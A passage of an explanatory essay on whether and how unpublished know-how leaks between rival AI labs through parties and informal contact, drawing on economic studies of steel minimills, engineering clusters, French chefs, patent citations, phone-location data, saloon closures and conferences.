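| Andreessen's assumption | Yes | He has theft in mind | He assumes that China did | Unknown |
| Dylan Patel and Wang on parties | Some of it, probably | Yes, they say | Plausible | No clear case |
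| Lambert and Raschka on ideas | Some of it, probably | Mostly through hiring | Yes, as the new employer | Plausible |
| GPT-4's design on a podcast | The choice of design was; the technique wasn't | Yes, if Hotz was right | Anyone could listen | Unknown |
| Rumour of a better Anthropic model | Yes, if true | Yes, if true | Anyone could listen | It included no method to use |
| Delano Avenue, 2016 | Less was secret then | The reported talk was about what to tell the public | Brockman heard it | No sign of it |
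| Karnofsky's household, 2017 | Unknown | Nothing reported | No rival mentioned | Nothing reported |
| Group houses, 2025 | The papers weren't; opinions of them might be | Nothing specific | Rivals lived there | Unknown |
| Dwarkesh Patel's dinner, 2025 | Nothing that Liu records | Nothing that Liu records | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Yes | A hacker stole it | No known link to one | Unknown |

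The table lists many people who could have leaked something, but the last column has very little in it, partly because only the rival could fill it in.

### Why missing proof changes so little

The lack of a fully documented case is only weak evidence that secrets rarely pass between labs at parties. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that secrets pass this way often or hardly ever. The reader might give a 10% chance that a fully documented case would have become public by now if they pass often, and a 2% chance if they hardly ever do. Finding no such case would then lower the reader's estimate that secrets pass often from 50% to about 48%. These numbers are invented, but the chance of a documented case should be low either way, because people rarely record what is said at parties.

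If no such case turns up, the reader should become slightly more sceptical:

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.48

Finding no documented case lowers the probability that secrets pass often from 50% to 48%, whereas finding one would have raised it to about 83%. So it makes sense to keep looking for a case and not to be reassured by the lack of one. The lack of a case also doesn't show that leakers are good at hiding frequent leaks, because it is still a little more likely if there are few leaks.

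Wang would probably have said "San Francisco parties" if guests were trading training settings, but he might well have said the same if they were only trading rumours about who was leaving. His answer is better evidence that people talk than of how much detail they give away. A witness who could describe the level of detail, even without naming the secret, would be more useful than several who repeat that everyone talks.

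### What would be stronger evidence

The most convincing evidence would come from the rival lab's own messages and records. An engineer at Lab B might write to a colleague that a friend at Lab A gets better results by leaving the hardest mathematics until last, and Lab B's records might show that it first tested that order the next morning. A court could obtain both documents in a lawsuit. The dates would be important. In the case of Mara and Tom, they would have shown that Lab B was testing the idea six weeks before the dinner, so it could not have got the idea there.

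Matching details can also be evidence of a leak, especially if they are arbitrary. Two labs that both save difficult mathematics for the end of training may have had the same idea independently, but coincidence is less likely if both start it at exactly the last 6% and one of them never tested 4% or 8%. A shared mistake would be even stronger evidence, because a sensible team would have no reason to arrive at it independently. Investigators would first have to rule out a common source, such as a paper or an engineer who had worked at both labs.

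Estimating how common the problem is would require asking researchers, who have good reason not to answer honestly. Survey designers can address this by having each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell from a "yes" what that person's true answer is. Suppose the question is "In the past year, has someone from another lab told you an unpublished training method?" and 60% answer "yes". About 50 percentage points of that come from heads. The other 10 come from the half who got tails, so roughly one researcher in five has heard such a method. A second question, about whether they then tried the method at work, would begin to fill in the table's last column.

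## Predicting when engineers share know-how with rivals

In the 1980s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked managers in the American steel industry whether they gave technical help to people at other steel companies, including competitors. Most said they did, and they had a fairly clear idea of what they would and wouldn't tell a competitor. If AI researchers make the same distinction, it should be possible to predict roughly which secrets they will trade.

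### Steel companies that helped their competitors

A minimill makes steel by melting scrap in an electric furnace instead of starting from iron ore. About 40 American companies ran minimills in the mid-1980s, and many of them competed with one another. The innovation researcher Eric von Hippel studied eleven of these companies in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988). He chose the four largest, picked six others at random, and added Quanex because some interviewees said it behaved unusually. He interviewed plant managers and others who knew the production process, mostly by telephone. He mainly asked whether the firm developed know-how that competitors would want, whether it traded that know-how, with whom, and what it held back.

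All ten of the other firms traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Typically, an engineer with a problem phoned someone at another company whom he had met at a conference. The second engineer refused if the information seemed vital to his own firm. If it was useful but not crucial, and the caller seemed able to help him one day, he answered as well as he could or suggested someone else to ask. Nobody kept a tally of favours, but the caller knew he owed one. Some firms went much further and trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

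Most of these firms had only small improvements to trade, such as modified rollers for shaping the steel. But one firm could roll a shape that no other minimill could make, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. For comparison, a minimill spent about $284 to make a ton of ordinary wire rod in 1981. The firm kept the method to itself for several years, until its production staff apparently explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

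Quanex didn't trade know-how. It told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the other minimills, though some of them disagreed, and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, who normally kept their methods secret.

In *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (1986), an earlier account of the same interviews, von Hippel calculated that if only half of all minimills traded know-how, a sample would include this many traders less than 1% of the time. That slightly overstates the evidence, because he chose the four largest firms deliberately. For the six randomly chosen firms alone, the chance that all would be traders is 1 in 64 under the same assumption, which still suggests that trading was common. But he couldn't check what managers told him about their own trading, and he didn't measure how often it happened.

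### When a trade pays

Von Hippel explains why a company would let its engineers share know-how with rivals by treating the exchange as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to let the other cooperate and give nothing back.

Suppose two competing firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A firm earns R from a piece of know-how that its competitor also has, and an additional amount D (von Hippel's ΔR) if the competitor doesn't have it. The table gives one firm's earnings in each case, first with formulas and then with invented numbers.

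| What happens | The firm earns | If R = 10 and D = 4 | If R = 10 and D = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms share | 2R | 20 | 20 |
| Neither firm shares | R + D | 14 | 25 |
| The firm takes without giving | 2R + D | 24 | 35 |
| The firm gives without receiving | R | 10 | 10 |

When D is 4, both firms do better if they both share than if neither does, because each earns 20 instead of 14. But each could earn 24 by taking the other's know-how and keeping its own. Whatever its competitor does, a firm earns 4 more by keeping quiet. Two firms that expected to deal with each other only once would therefore not trade, and each would miss out on 6.

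When D is 15, trading leaves both firms worse off even if they trust each other completely, because each gets 20 instead of the 25 it would get by not trading. In general, trading can benefit both firms only if R is greater than D.

Von Hippel thought that R was usually greater, because most know-how isn't vital and any competent firm could work it out with some time and money. In his example, an aerospace engineer was struggling to make a part precisely enough from a new composite material. The engineer called someone at a rival firm, who told him about the mould design and processing temperatures that had solved the same problem there. Without that call, his firm could have kept scrapping bad parts until he found a solution himself.

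The value of know-how can also change over time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared freely, but stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract. Competitors had too little time left to develop the missing know-how themselves, so keeping it exclusive was worth much more. The engineers said they began sharing again once the government awarded the contract.

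### Why the firms have to expect another exchange

Cheating becomes less attractive if it ends a valuable relationship. The following calculation is standard game theory and isn't in von Hippel's chapter. Suppose the two firms have new know-how to exchange at regular intervals, and if either cheats, the other never shares with it again. The *discount factor*, δ, is what a profit of 1 at the next exchange is worth to a firm today. It is less than 1 because the firm would rather have the money sooner and because the next exchange might never happen.

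A firm that cheats gains D immediately. At every later exchange, it earns R + D instead of 2R, so it loses R − D each time. The value today of all those later losses is (R − D) × δ ÷ (1 − δ). The firm has no reason to cheat if this is at least as large as D:

(R − D) × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ D, which simplifies to δ ≥ D ÷ R

With R = 10 and D = 4, the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.4. A firm that cheated would gain 4 now and lose 6 at each later exchange. If it expected only a one in three chance of each further exchange, δ would be at most about 0.33, and it would do better to cheat now. With D = 15, δ would have to be at least 1.5, which is impossible.

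This reasoning also depends on each firm noticing when the other cheats. An engineer who gets bad advice about a furnace will usually find out when he tries it. A rival who has solved a problem but denies it is much harder to catch.

### Whom the steel managers told

Von Hippel's interviews showed that firms traded know-how, but not whether managers made each decision the way his model suggests. Stephan Schrader tested this in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990), using a questionnaire he mailed to 477 technical managers at minimills and specialty steel companies in August 1987. He asked half of them about the last time they had given technical information to someone at another steel company, and the other half about the last time they had refused. He asked about specific occasions because he thought people would be more likely to rationalise their behaviour when describing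 it in general. He received 294 usable replies.

In the year before the survey, 83% of the managers had given technical information to a colleague at another steel company. Refusals were less common, and 43 of the managers who got the questionnaire about refusals said they hadn't refused anyone. Schrader collected descriptions of 119 occasions when managers shared information and 85 when they didn't.

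The best predictor of sharing was whether the manager expected it to make the other person more willing to help in future. Managers were also more likely to help someone with a lot of technical knowledge, who would presumably have more to offer in return. They were less likely to share information that was important to their own firm or hard for the other person to get elsewhere, which are roughly the cases where the model's D is large.

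They were also less willing to help competitors, but about 29% of the exchanges went to firms that were probably competitors. Schrader inferred that two firms competed from whether they sold similar products to the same customers. He didn't ask directly because, when he tested the questionnaire, he found that managers would be much less willing to accept it if it asked whether they had helped a competitor.

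Friendship made no significant difference to whether managers answered a request, but Schrader suggested that it might affect whom people ask. If AI researchers behave the same way, those who share a house might ask each other more questions but answer them just as carefully. But Schrader studied requests for information, which gave the managers a moment to decide. We can learn little from his results about someone like Mara, whose housemates hadn't asked how to rescue a training run.

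Managers at firms that took part in this trading also rated their firms' success higher, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.7 at firms that didn't. This is weak evidence that trading helps a firm, because the same manager supplied both answers and successful firms may attract more people who want to trade with them.

Schrader warned that the pattern might differ in industries where people often change jobs and where it is hard to connect an employee's work with the firm's results. Frontier labs clearly have the first feature. But a pilot study in aerospace, an industry he thought had similar features, found much the same pattern as in steel.

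### What the engineers in a Danish cluster learned

A Danish survey asked engineers about receiving knowledge rather than giving it, in a setting more like San Francisco. By 2001, about 35 wireless communications companies had grown up around Aalborg, in northern Denmark, many of them started by people who had left another local firm. Dahl and Pedersen (2003), in *Knowledge Flows through Informal Contacts in Industrial Clusters*, analysed replies from 346 engineers at 19 of the companies. The survey defined an informal contact as someone at another company in the cluster whom the engineer knew socially and didn't deal with under a formal agreement.

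About 76% of the engineers had at least one such contact. Of these, 66% were in touch with former colleagues, 50% with former classmates and 47% with private friends. But only 41% of the engineers with contacts had learned something from them that they could use in their current job, or about 30% of all the engineers who replied.

More than 80% of the engineers who had learned something useful mentioned general knowledge. More than 30% (about 30 people, or roughly one in eleven of all respondents) had received technical knowledge about new products, which companies would be more likely to want to protect. Over 60% of those who had learned something rated it of medium or high value to their work. Engineers in research and development were less likely than managers to have learned anything useful (36% compared with 55%).

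The survey comes close to measuring the third part of the four-part test, whether someone at another company received the information. It doesn't establish whether the information was secret or whether the two companies competed. An engineer could have reported receiving technical knowledge about a new product after hearing that a phone would have a colour screen, or after hearing how to build the screen. The survey covered only the 19 companies whose managers had agreed to recommend it to their staff, so it may have missed the most secretive ones.

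Among engineers whose contracts limited their freedom to work for a competitor, 63% had an informal contact at another company, compared with 79% of the others. Dahl and Pedersen concluded that restrictive employers succeed in limiting informal networking. They may be right, but engineers with restrictive contracts could also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how long they had worked in the area. Even if the restrictions did reduce contact, most engineers bound by them still knew someone at another company.

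### Conversations that produce new ideas

Von Hippel's model assumes both firms start with know-how that already works, but researchers often talk before they have reached that point. One suggests an idea, and the other sees how to improve it. Economists have modeled this kind of conversation as two competitors taking turns, with each new idea building on the one before. The listener has a probability p of thinking of the next idea. Each new idea is worth a fraction b of the previous one, and the two firms compete for a fraction θ of their customers.

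A speaker who reveals an idea gives up an advantage with the customers that both firms want. In return, the speaker may hear a further idea that the listener couldn't have had otherwise. If both sides speak honestly, it pays to continue the conversation when

p × b ≥ θ

Suppose the listener has a 50% chance (p) of improving on an idea and each idea is worth 95% (b) of the one before. Then p × b is 0.475. Two firms that compete for 10% of their customers will continue to talk, but if they compete for 60%, the first person with a good idea should keep it secret. The model also predicts that competitors won't exchange ideas honestly if neither needs the other's last idea to produce the next one. A liar would then lose nothing, because the listener wouldn't discover the lie until after the conversation.

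When the conversation ends, one of the two may want to discuss the result with a third person. This is a harder decision because the speaker has to reveal everything the first conversation produced in the hope of another improvement. With the same numbers and competition for 10% of the customers, starting the second conversation is worthwhile only if the first produced no more than six ideas. So rough ideas should spread widely, and well-developed ones should stay with the few people who worked on them.

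The rumour that Anthropic was holding back a better model fits this prediction, since it spread as far as a podcast but included no method. But a rumour is also easier to remember and repeat than a method, so it might have spread just as widely without anyone making this calculation.

### How French chefs protect their recipes

In the models so far, someone who cheats loses only one relationship. Someone who betrays a confidence may also lose the trust of everyone else who hears about it. Fauchart and von Hippel studied this in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems* (2008) by interviewing 10 leading French chefs and analysing questionnaires from 94. A chef's recipes can win a restaurant a Michelin star, but patents and copyright give recipes little protection. Trade secret law could protect some techniques, but the chefs rarely used it because they thought it would cost more than it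 was worth.

The chefs relied on three unwritten rules. A chef shouldn't copy a colleague's recipe exactly, should get permission before passing on a secret a colleague has revealed, and should credit whoever created an important recipe. In questionnaire answers, chefs were significantly more likely to refuse information to a colleague they thought might break the rules. One chef told Fauchart and von Hippel that if someone copied a recipe exactly, "we won't communicate information to him in the future."

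The steel managers had a similar rule. In pilot interviews, they told Schrader that someone who received information from one firm shouldn't pass it to another. The recipient could say that the information existed and suggest asking the firm it came from. Word of uncooperative behaviour spread quickly through the industry, so a manager who cheated one colleague risked losing several others.

This kind of punishment works only if people discover the violation. A chef may recognise a copied dish on a competitor's menu, but Mara would have trouble recognising her team's method in Lab B's model. The punishment also matters less to someone who no longer needs information from the group. The rule against passing on secrets protects the person who revealed them, but a lab's secrets belong to the lab, so friends from rival labs could follow the chefs' rules perfectly while all breaching their contracts.

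### Sharing with everyone

Engineers who trade know-how share it only with people who can share something useful in return, but some firms have made theirs public. Between 1850 and 1875, ironmakers in England's Cleveland district saved fuel by building taller furnaces and blowing hotter air into them, and at least some of them published their designs and results. Robert Allen named this behaviour in *Collective invention* (1983).

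Von Hippel recounts that Allen was puzzled by the ironmakers' open sharing, because cheaper production should have lowered the price of iron and with it each firm's income. Von Hippel suspected that the firms had really been trading. They may have shared valuable know-how privately and published it only when it no longer gave them an advantage. Historians would have trouble distinguishing this from open sharing using published records. Readers of AI papers have the same trouble, because they can rarely tell from a paper how long the lab held it back or what the authors left out.

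*Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2017), which covers three nineteenth-century cases, offers a different explanation. Suppose an old furnace makes iron for £5 a ton and a new one makes it for £3, excluding construction costs. While there are too few new furnaces to supply everyone, some customers still have to buy from the old ones, so the price stays at £5 or more. The owner of a new furnace who finds a way to cut his costs to £2.50 can tell the owner of another without affecting the price or his own profit. Once new furnaces can supply the whole market, competition between them can push the price down towards their own costs, and sharing starts to cost the owner money. That would help explain why such periods of open sharing often ended.

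AI labs went through a similar change. When Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, no company was selling anything like ChatGPT, so keeping the design exclusive was probably worth less than it would be today. Now the labs sell similar products to many of the same customers. D in von Hippel's model has risen, and the labs have become more secretive, as the model predicts. But OpenAI also gave safety as a reason, and a company might become more secretive for other reasons the model leaves out.

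### Which AI insights the model predicts people will trade

People outside a lab can't measure R and D for its insights, but they can often judge whether keeping an insight exclusive is worth more than using one that a competitor also has. The following predictions assume that researchers act in their lab's interest.

| Insight | Value of keeping it exclusive | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for a common software fault | Small, because another team would find one in a few days | Traded freely |
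| A warning that a safety test gives false results | Small, because an accident at one lab could damage the others | Traded or published |
| A rough idea for a research direction | Small until somebody develops it | Discussed widely |
| A method that failed | As large as the time and computing that a rival would waste on it | Traded if the mistake is cheap |
| The training method behind the next model | Large until the rival works it out | Withheld, at least until release |

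The table is consistent with Anthropic's policy of publishing safety research while holding back findings about capabilities, and with the aerospace engineers' habits. A researcher is likely to be most guarded in the months before a release and more willing to talk about the same model a year later, when competitors have either worked out the method or moved on.

Schrader considered it safer for steelmakers to share information about reducing costs than about improving quality. Better steel could win a competitor more customers, while lower costs would mostly raise its profits, because steel prices didn't closely follow production costs. The same rule would be a mistake at an AI lab, because a cheaper training method lets a competitor train a better model for the same money.

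The number of labs that already know a secret also matters. If four out of five labs use a method, each of them loses little by telling the fifth, but a lab that is alone in using it has far more to lose. A secret may therefore be hard to get from the first lab and much easier to get once two or three others have it, without anyone becoming more careless.

If Amodei was right that some secrets are worth $100 million, the model predicts that labs will almost never gain by trading them. So researchers from rival labs may well talk about technical problems all the time without saying much about the most valuable secrets.

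### When the engineer's interest differs from the lab's

When rival companies share know-how about furnaces or training runs, individual employees do the talking, and their gains and losses can be quite different from their company's.

Suppose Mara owns 0.01% of Lab A, and one of its secrets is worth $10 million more if Lab B never learns it. If she tells a friend at Lab B, her shares lose $1,000 in value. The friend might return the favour with help on a difficult problem or a job recommendation, which could easily be worth more than that to her. Getting caught should worry her more than the fall in her shares. If her job is worth $1 million to her, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $10,000, ten times what she loses on the shares. These figures are invented, but even a generous grant of shares leaves an employee bearing only a tiny part of the lab's loss.

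Von Hippel recognised that an engineer might trade know-how partly to become more attractive to other employers. He thought this motive could also encourage discretion, since nobody wants to hire someone who betrays an employer's vital secrets. That seems plausible when the new employer knows what the engineer revealed, but a friend who benefited from a secret may describe the engineer who shared it as helpful.

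The friend also owes the favour to Mara personally. If she moves to Lab C before he returns it, Lab A has given up the secret and Lab C gets the benefit. In an industry where people change jobs every few years, a trade that would have benefited a lab over ten years may end up as a loss for that lab. Mara may still have good reason to make the trade, because her friendship can survive the move.

Mara's interests can also make her too cautious. If Lab A dismisses anyone who discusses its work, she will refuse to trade even when the lab would gain, because she would be risking her job for a benefit that goes mostly to her employer. When R was 10 and D was 4, each firm lost 6 by refusing to trade. The steel companies accepted some bad trades to get the good ones. Their top managers gave general guidelines and left individual decisions to the engineers.

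That requires engineers to know what is valuable. The production staff who explained the special rolling method may have thought it was a minor improvement, while the sales department knew that it brought in an extra $140 a ton. A researcher who works on one part of a training system could make the same mistake if she doesn't know that the next model depends on that part.

The model doesn't cover careless remarks or disclosures made on principle, because the person talking doesn't expect anything in return. The steel managers' bosses generally knew about the trading and approved of it, but engineers in some of the other industries von Hippel studied traded more secretly. Trading between frontier labs would probably have to be secret too. A researcher who brought back a useful idea from a friend couldn't easily tell her manager what she had given in return, so the lab couldn't judge whether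 the exchange was worthwhile.

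## Measuring how far meeting in person spreads knowledge

The steel managers and the Danish engineers were describing their own conversations, which people can forget or prefer not to admit to. Economists have looked for traces of conversations in other records, mostly patents. Paul Krugman doubted that there were any, and UCLA Anderson Review quotes his 1991 remark that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail".

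Even a trace of a conversation wouldn't show whether it spread knowledge, because people who meet tend to be alike. Suppose two engineers from different companies drink at the same bar, and a year later their companies' chips look similar. One may have learned something from the other. But perhaps they chose that bar because chip designers go there, and both would have had the same idea without meeting. Or one may have already read about the other's design and come to the bar to ask about it, so the knowledge came before the meeting. To find out what meeting adds, a researcher needs people who met, or failed to meet, for reasons unrelated to their work.

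### Bars and job changes in Silicon Valley

The best-known account of talk between technology companies, AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994), is qualitative. It compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. Saxenian described Valley engineers who changed jobs often and kept in touch with former colleagues, so an engineer with a problem usually knew someone at another company to ask. According to Atkin, Chen and Popov's *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (2022), she argued that frequent meetings, and the knowledge people picked up at them, did much to put the Valley ahead.

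In 1983 the journalist Tom Wolfe wrote that semiconductor workers went to the Wagon Wheel and other bars after work to "have a drink and gossip and brag and trade war stories". The stories were about phase jitters and bubble memories, so they were at least talking about technology. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, a more recent economics paper, classes the passage as anecdotal evidence. That seems fair, since Wolfe doesn't mention anyone who went back to the office and used what they had heard.

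Saxenian's comparison also covers only two regions, which differed in more than how their engineers socialized. For instance, Massachusetts, unlike California, enforced noncompete agreements. Her two channels, job changes and conversation, are also hard to separate, because an engineer who joins a competitor takes her knowledge with her and then keeps going out for drinks with her former colleagues. Only the conversation is informal leakage, but either channel could have helped Silicon Valley.

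### Whether inventors cite their neighbours

Patents do leave a paper trail, because they cite relevant earlier inventions. If an inventor in San Jose cites a patent from a company across the road, she probably knew about that company's work. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1993), Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson checked how often patents came from the same place as the patents they cited.

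A simple count of local citations would have been misleading, because chip companies cite other chip companies, and many of them are in the same valley whether or not their engineers ever speak. So the researchers paired each citing patent with a control, a patent of about the same date in the same technology class that didn't cite the original. In an invented example, 10% of the citing patents come from the original's metropolitan area and 4% of the controls do. The clustering of the industry accounts for the 4%, and the other 6 percentage points need a different explanation, such as talk between neighbours. In the real data, Atkin and colleagues put the gap at between 3.2 and 7.5 percentage points, leaving out companies that cited themselves.

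The method works only if the controls come from the same line of work as the citing patents. In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean argued that the technology classes were too broad to ensure this. If one class covered every musical instrument, the control for a guitar patent might be a piano patent from the other side of the country. Guitar makers would then seem to learn from their neighbours simply because most guitar makers lived in one city. When Thompson and Fox-Kean chose controls from much narrower subclasses, the local effect shrank, and with their strictest matching it disappeared.

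Jaffe and colleagues defended their result in a reply the same year. Narrow matching also has a drawback, since many patents have no close match and drop out of the comparison. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* repeated the analysis on American patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, using several measures of how close two technologies were. It found that the local effect had grown since the 1980s. The effect is probably real, but its size depends a good deal on the choice of controls.

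It is still an effect of distance, and conversation may not explain all of it. Neighbours also hire from each other, use the same suppliers and may even have the same patent lawyer.

### Phones in the same place at the same time

Atkin and colleagues tried to measure meetings directly. They used location data that phone apps had collected between September 2016 and November 2017, and assigned a phone to a workplace if it was there during at least 20 different hours in a month. In the month with the most data, this gave them about 51,500 workers at companies within 50 miles of Stanford University that had patents or patent applications.

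They divided the region into squares about 150 metres across, roughly a city block. Two people from different buildings "met" if both spent at least ten minutes in the same square during the same half-hour. Three people from one company in a coffee shop with two from another counted as six meetings. Some phones report their position more often than others, so Atkin and colleagues divided by the number of meetings that the data could have shown:

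probability of meeting = observed meetings ÷ possible meetings

The map shows Apple and Google staff in the same place at the same time, at each other's offices but also at shopping malls, schools, golf clubs and doctors' surgeries. It doesn't show whether any of them spoke, and two strangers in neighbouring shops would count as having met.

Companies whose staff met more often also cited each other's patents more often. But an engineer who comes across a competitor's patent may arrange lunch with its inventor, and then the citation causes the meeting. To get round this, Atkin and colleagues used the movements of the companies' neighbours as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes how often people meet but has no other connection with what they cite.

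Suppose a medical equipment designer has offices next door to Apple, and a catering firm is next door to Google. If the designer's staff and the caterer's cooks often eat at the same restaurants, the area's roads and restaurants probably bring Apple and Google staff together too. Google's interest in learning from Apple wouldn't affect where the cooks eat. Atkin and colleagues looked at businesses within a kilometre of each company, and kept only pairs whose industries neither cited nor supplied each other. They also excluded meetings within five kilometres of either company, in case a company had chosen its office for the meeting places nearby.

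They estimate that removing a quarter of all meetings would reduce citations by about 8%. They call this similar in size to the gap in the 1993 study, but their figure is a percentage change in the number of citations and the 1993 figure is a difference in percentage points, so the similarity doesn't mean much. The 8% is also a reduction from a low base, since only about 1 in 580 pairs of workplaces had any citation between them.

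Atkin and colleagues' checks bear directly on parties. The neighbours' meetings on nights and weekends gave much the same estimate as those in working hours. They argue that planned business meetings should depend more on where people go during the working day, so the similarity suggests that chance meetings spread the knowledge. They suspect that most of these were between people who already knew each other, such as former colleagues in the same queue for coffee. Their explanation is plausible, but failing to find a difference between two estimates doesn't show that they are equal.

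The other check adjusted for the workers seen in the data moving from one company to another, and the estimate didn't change. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that contact spreads knowledge without anyone changing employer, but it is incomplete because the data covered only about a fifth of American smartphone users and would have missed most moves.

The timing is less reassuring, because Atkin and colleagues got similar results whether they compared citations with meetings six months earlier, as they normally did, or with no delay. They say they can't connect particular meetings to particular citations. They also can't rule out that an inventor who met someone from Apple cited Apple instead of another company, in which case the meeting changed the source of the knowledge but not the amount.

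### What happened when the saloons closed

There are many stories about inventions that began in bars, including the first electronic digital computer and the MRI machine (Andrews, *Bar Talk*, 2021). These stories can't show that bars help people invent, because nobody has recorded the bar conversations that produced no inventions. Andrews found a better test in the early twentieth century, when American states banned alcohol one after another before national prohibition began in 1920.

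Until a state banned alcohol, each of its counties could decide whether to allow it. A state ban therefore closed the saloons in "wet" counties but changed little in counties that were already "dry". Skilled workers from different firms talked about their trade in saloons, and some saloons had names like "Mechanics' Exchange". Workers like these also took out patents, and in 1910 the most common occupations among inventors included machinists, carpenters and labourers.

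Andrews compared the two kinds of county before and after each ban:

effect of the ban = change in patents in wet counties − change in patents in dry counties

Anything that affected both kinds of county equally, such as a recession, cancels out. A county that was turning religious might have closed its own saloons and also lost interest in new ideas, so he used only counties that had kept the same law for at least five years. For his main comparison, the counties also had to have voted to keep it.

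In his 2021 draft, Andrews estimated that patenting in wet counties fell by 8–18% relative to dry ones. In his main comparison, it fell by 3.7 patents a year per million residents, from a starting level of 24. Andrews (2023) summarised a later version, in which the estimated fall was 13–35%. Because the estimates changed so much between versions, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

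The pattern is consistent with saloon closures causing the fall in patenting. Patenting by women, who rarely went to saloons, hardly fell. The fall was larger where there had been more bartenders per head, and smaller where people could gather in barbershops instead. In states where voters rejected a statewide ban, saloons stayed open and patenting in wet counties didn't change relative to dry ones. Andrews also found no sign that lower alcohol consumption, migration or a local slump explained the result.

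Patenting roughly recovered within five or six years, as people found other places to meet. The two versions contradict each other on who they met there. In the 2021 draft, inventors who already had patents worked less with their old collaborators and more with new ones. In the 2023 summary, they struggled to find new collaborators but kept working with the old ones about as much as before.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to reduce leaks by keeping staff away from parties. If the later version is right, closing a meeting place mainly stops people from making new contacts, and old friends at rival labs would keep talking elsewhere.

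However, Andrews counted inventions, not knowledge passing from one firm to another. Patents might have fallen because a carpenter could no longer go to the saloon to meet an investor or someone who could draw his invention for the patent office. The fall also doesn't show that anyone in a saloon had been giving away an employer's secrets.

### A cancelled conference and a shared office building

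In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. Thousands of academics had planned to go, and the cancellation had nothing to do with how closely their research was related. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) used data on 17,467 academics and found that the cancellation made a person 16% less likely to write an article with another person who had planned to attend.

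Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, which covered an earlier presentation of the research, gives a smaller loss. The researchers had expected 624 joint papers from people due at the meeting, but only 548 appeared, a shortfall of 12%. Academics at distant universities who worked on closely related subjects lost the most. They presumably had the most to discuss and the fewest other chances to do so.

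Two of the same researchers, De Leon and McQuillin (2020), studied 29,142 papers in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* and found that presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. A political scientist can email a paper to anyone, so meeting in person seems to add something beyond the text. The reason might only be that people remember a paper better when they have met its author.

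The study is of limited use for understanding how secrets leak, because the political scientists in it were presenting papers they hoped other people would use. An AI researcher presenting a poster also hopes people will use the work on it, but not the unpublished follow-up, and the study did not measure what people reveal by accident.

*(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2022) tracked which web technologies start-ups adopted, rather than relying on patents or papers. A large co-working building had assigned offices at random to 251 start-ups, so they couldn't choose their neighbours. Start-ups were more likely to adopt a technology if a company close by already used it. Among companies on the same floor, the effect disappeared beyond about 20 metres.

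This comes closer than a citation does to meeting the last part of the four-part test, since the second company used a technology. But the technologies were available to anyone who wanted them. A neighbour could add the news that one of them worked well, and perhaps some help setting it up. The steel managers freely traded roughly this kind of knowledge.

The 20-metre finding is compatible with the smartphone study, where meetings miles from the office made a difference, because researchers who work across the city from each other can still sit together at dinner. Roche and colleagues measured the distance between people's offices, while Atkin and colleagues measured whether people were in the same place at all.

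### How soon rivals found out

Edwin Mansfield asked companies about secrets more directly in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a survey of 100 American manufacturing firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, at least some of them generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked. Processes tended to leak more slowly than products, presumably because customers can take a product apart but don't see the factory.

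Knowledge spread through different channels in different industries. In some, people moved between firms, engineers talked informally with people they knew elsewhere, and specialists exchanged information at professional meetings. In others, suppliers and customers passed on much of what they saw, or competitors studied patent applications and took products apart.

A company's decision to develop something, unlike a patent citation, is usually secret at first, so Mansfield's survey covers the first three parts of the four-part test reasonably well. But his figures are firms' estimates, not dated records. They also combine every route, so they don't show how much sooner rivals found out because engineers talked; without conversations at professional meetings, the average might have been 13 months or 30.

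### What carries over to AI

| Study | What counted as contact | What counted as knowledge spreading | Would it reveal a leaked secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | Being in the same metropolitan area | Citing a patent | No, the cited patent was public |
| Atkin and colleagues | Two phones in the same block | Citing a patent or application | No, for the same reason |
| Andrews | Having legal saloons in the county | Taking out a patent | No, an inventor wouldn't admit to using one |
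| Campos and colleagues | Being due at the same conference | Writing an article together | No, co-authors share on purpose |
| de Leon and McQuillin | Presenting a paper | Being cited | No, the author had presented it |
| Roche and colleagues | Having an office nearby | Adopting a neighbour's web technology | No, anyone could get the technology |
| Mansfield | Any route | A rival knowing | Yes, but not whether talk was the cause |

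Suppose an engineer at Lab B hears in a bar how Lab A orders its training text. Lab A hasn't published the method, so she has nothing to cite, and if she later writes a paper, she has good reason not to mention the conversation. A study that uses citations to measure the spread of knowledge would miss this leak, no matter how many phones it tracked to see who met.

This also means the 8% from Silicon Valley is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much leaks, because two different situations would produce the same citations. Secrets could be passing between companies in addition to the published knowledge that shows up in citations. Or engineers could be talking freely about each other's patents but stopping when the conversation reaches unpublished work, as the model of know-how trading predicts for the most valuable secrets.

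The general finding that contact matters does carry over to AI research. Political scientists, start-ups and patenting companies in Silicon Valley all seem to have learned things from people they met that they would otherwise have learned later or not at all. AI researchers are unlikely to be an exception, particularly as many of them live in the region that Atkin and colleagues studied.

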